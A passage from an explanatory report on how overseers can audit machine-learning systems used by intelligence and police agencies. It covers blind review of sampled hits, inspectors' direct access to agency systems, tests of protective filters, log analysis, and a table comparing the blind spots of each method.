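The most direct test is to have other people examine real hits. The overseer asks the agency to freeze its list of hits for the year, draws some at random, and gives the files to staff with security clearance. Their review is blind if they can see neither the model's score nor the first reviewer's decision. The overseer can also mix in records that the model did not select, so that the staff can't tell which files were hits.

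The overseer should sample approved and rejected hits separately. Suppose the office flagged 8,000 deposits, and its reviewers approved 6,000, from which the office reports a precision of 75%. Blind reviewers examine 200 hits from each group:

| First decision | Total hits | Correct hits in the sample of 200 | Estimated correct hits in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 6,000 | 140 | 4,200 |
| Rejected | 2,000 | 10 | 100 |

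The estimated precision is 4,300 out of 8,000, or 54%, with a 95% interval of about 49% to 59%. The overseer also learns that the office's reviewers wrongly approved about 1,800 deposits and dismissed about 100 that did involve laundering. The agency can publish all these figures without identifying any account holder.

This method corrects for the agency's choice of sample and, to a large extent, for its labels. It also lets the overseer define what counts as an error. But if the file is wrong, blind reviewers who read the same file as the first reviewer may make the same mistake, so for some of the sample they should check original documents or other sources. When a hit is a prediction, two blind reviewers can agree even though neither is able to check it.

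Blind review also gives each person in the sample a second individual review. The overseer can have wrong decisions corrected in those 400 cases, but still doesn't know which of the other approved deposits are among the 1,800 mistakes.

### What intelligence oversight bodies can look at

The German constitutional court accepted random checks as a way to supervise thousands of police analyses. Whether an overseer can draw such samples from an intelligence agency depends on its access to the agency's systems. *Data-driven Intelligence Oversight* (Vieth and Wetzling, 2019) identified bodies in Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland that had direct access, meaning that inspectors could log into the agencies' systems and retrieve data of their own choosing. Vieth and Wetzling did not consider their list complete, and the situation may have changed since then.

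Swiss overseers could log in from their own offices, while those in Britain, Denmark and Norway used terminals at the agencies. In MI5's system, British inspectors checked a random sample of applications to access bulk communications data, and could also search for every application that contained a word such as "journalist". Because officials cannot predict what inspectors will open, they have more reason to follow the rules in every case. But like the German police's written reasons, these applications do not show whether a model selected the right records.

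Vieth and Wetzling proposed seven tools for overseers, one of which would test the filters that agencies use to remove protected communications. The overseer would compile a secret list of telephone numbers and addresses that should not be in the stored data, and a program would search for them. A simple first test could look for numbers with the country's own dialling code in a database of foreign communications. Later tests could look for citizens who work abroad in protected professions.

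If the program were applied to a system like Germany's domestic message filter, it would also search messages that no analyst had opened. Finding a domestic number would be strong evidence of an error, but even if the program found none, the messages could still include some from people in Germany who use foreign numbers that are not on the list.

Another tool would search log files, the automatic records of who used a database and when. A program could look for an analyst who opens one file unusually often or works at strange hours, and an inspector could then replay the analyst's searches in order. Broad search patterns would produce many false alerts, so overseers could end up with a long queue of alerts to check. Vieth and Wetzling also quote Emil Bock Greve, head of the Danish oversight board's secretariat, who warned that overseers have to check whether the logs are complete and correct.

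A log entry such as "file changed" is of little use to an inspector. To check a learned model, the inspector would need the model's version, the score, the threshold and the reviewer's decision for each hit. The scores of records the model did not flag would also be useful, because the inspector could then sample records from just below the threshold.

The other proposed tools are alerts about risky sharing with foreign agencies, monitoring of deletions, warrant tracking, a ranking of systems by risk, and regular talks with telephone and internet companies. Vieth and Wetzling present all seven as additions to ordinary inspections, in which people read files and question staff. They acknowledge that overseers might duplicate checks the agencies already run, but think relying on those checks alone would be a mistake.

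An American oversight body could start by questioning the agencies that use AI. In July 2024, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, suggested that the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board report publicly on whether AI recommendations influence who becomes a surveillance target or goes on a watchlist (*Full Statement of Miranda Bogen*, 2024). The board reviews American counterterrorism programmes and has access to classified information. If the recommendations do have an influence, she wanted the board to ask how far staff defer to them and how the agencies test the systems. She also warned that reviewers may lower a system's threshold and so let in more errors. An overseer would notice this only if the agency recorded every change.

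Bogen cautioned that technical evaluations give "no guarantees about the veracity or reliability of specific outputs", and argued that people should approve any action that may affect someone's rights, such as making them a surveillance target. The options differ in what an overseer can learn and in what stays hidden:

| Option | Access needed | Question it answers | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
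| Full report | The agency's counts | Are the figures complete and consistent? | Wrong labels and invented figures |
| Drift monitoring | Monthly figures from a fixed sampling method | Has performance fallen below an agreed limit? | New methods that the model misses |
| Check on routing | Scoring method and a sample of items that no person saw | How many errors bypass the reviewers? | Whether reviewers correct the errors they receive |
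| Overseer's test set | Permission to run the model | What are its recall and false positive rate on known cases? | Kinds of cases that nobody has ever caught |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A commitment and a proof, but not the model | Did this model achieve this result on these data? | Wrong labels, unsuitable data and a different model in use |
| Secure computation | Cooperation of several agencies | What is the total of their secret counts? | False counts |
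| Seeded cases | Permission to insert records | How well do the model and reviewers handle planted cases? | Real cases that are harder than planted ones |
| Blind review | Real records and cleared staff | How many sampled decisions were correct? | Errors in the file itself and decisions outside the sample |
| Search for protected identifiers | Stored data | Has the filter let listed people through? | Protected people who are not on the list |
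| Log analysis | Detailed and complete logs | Who used the system, and how? | Anything the system did not record |
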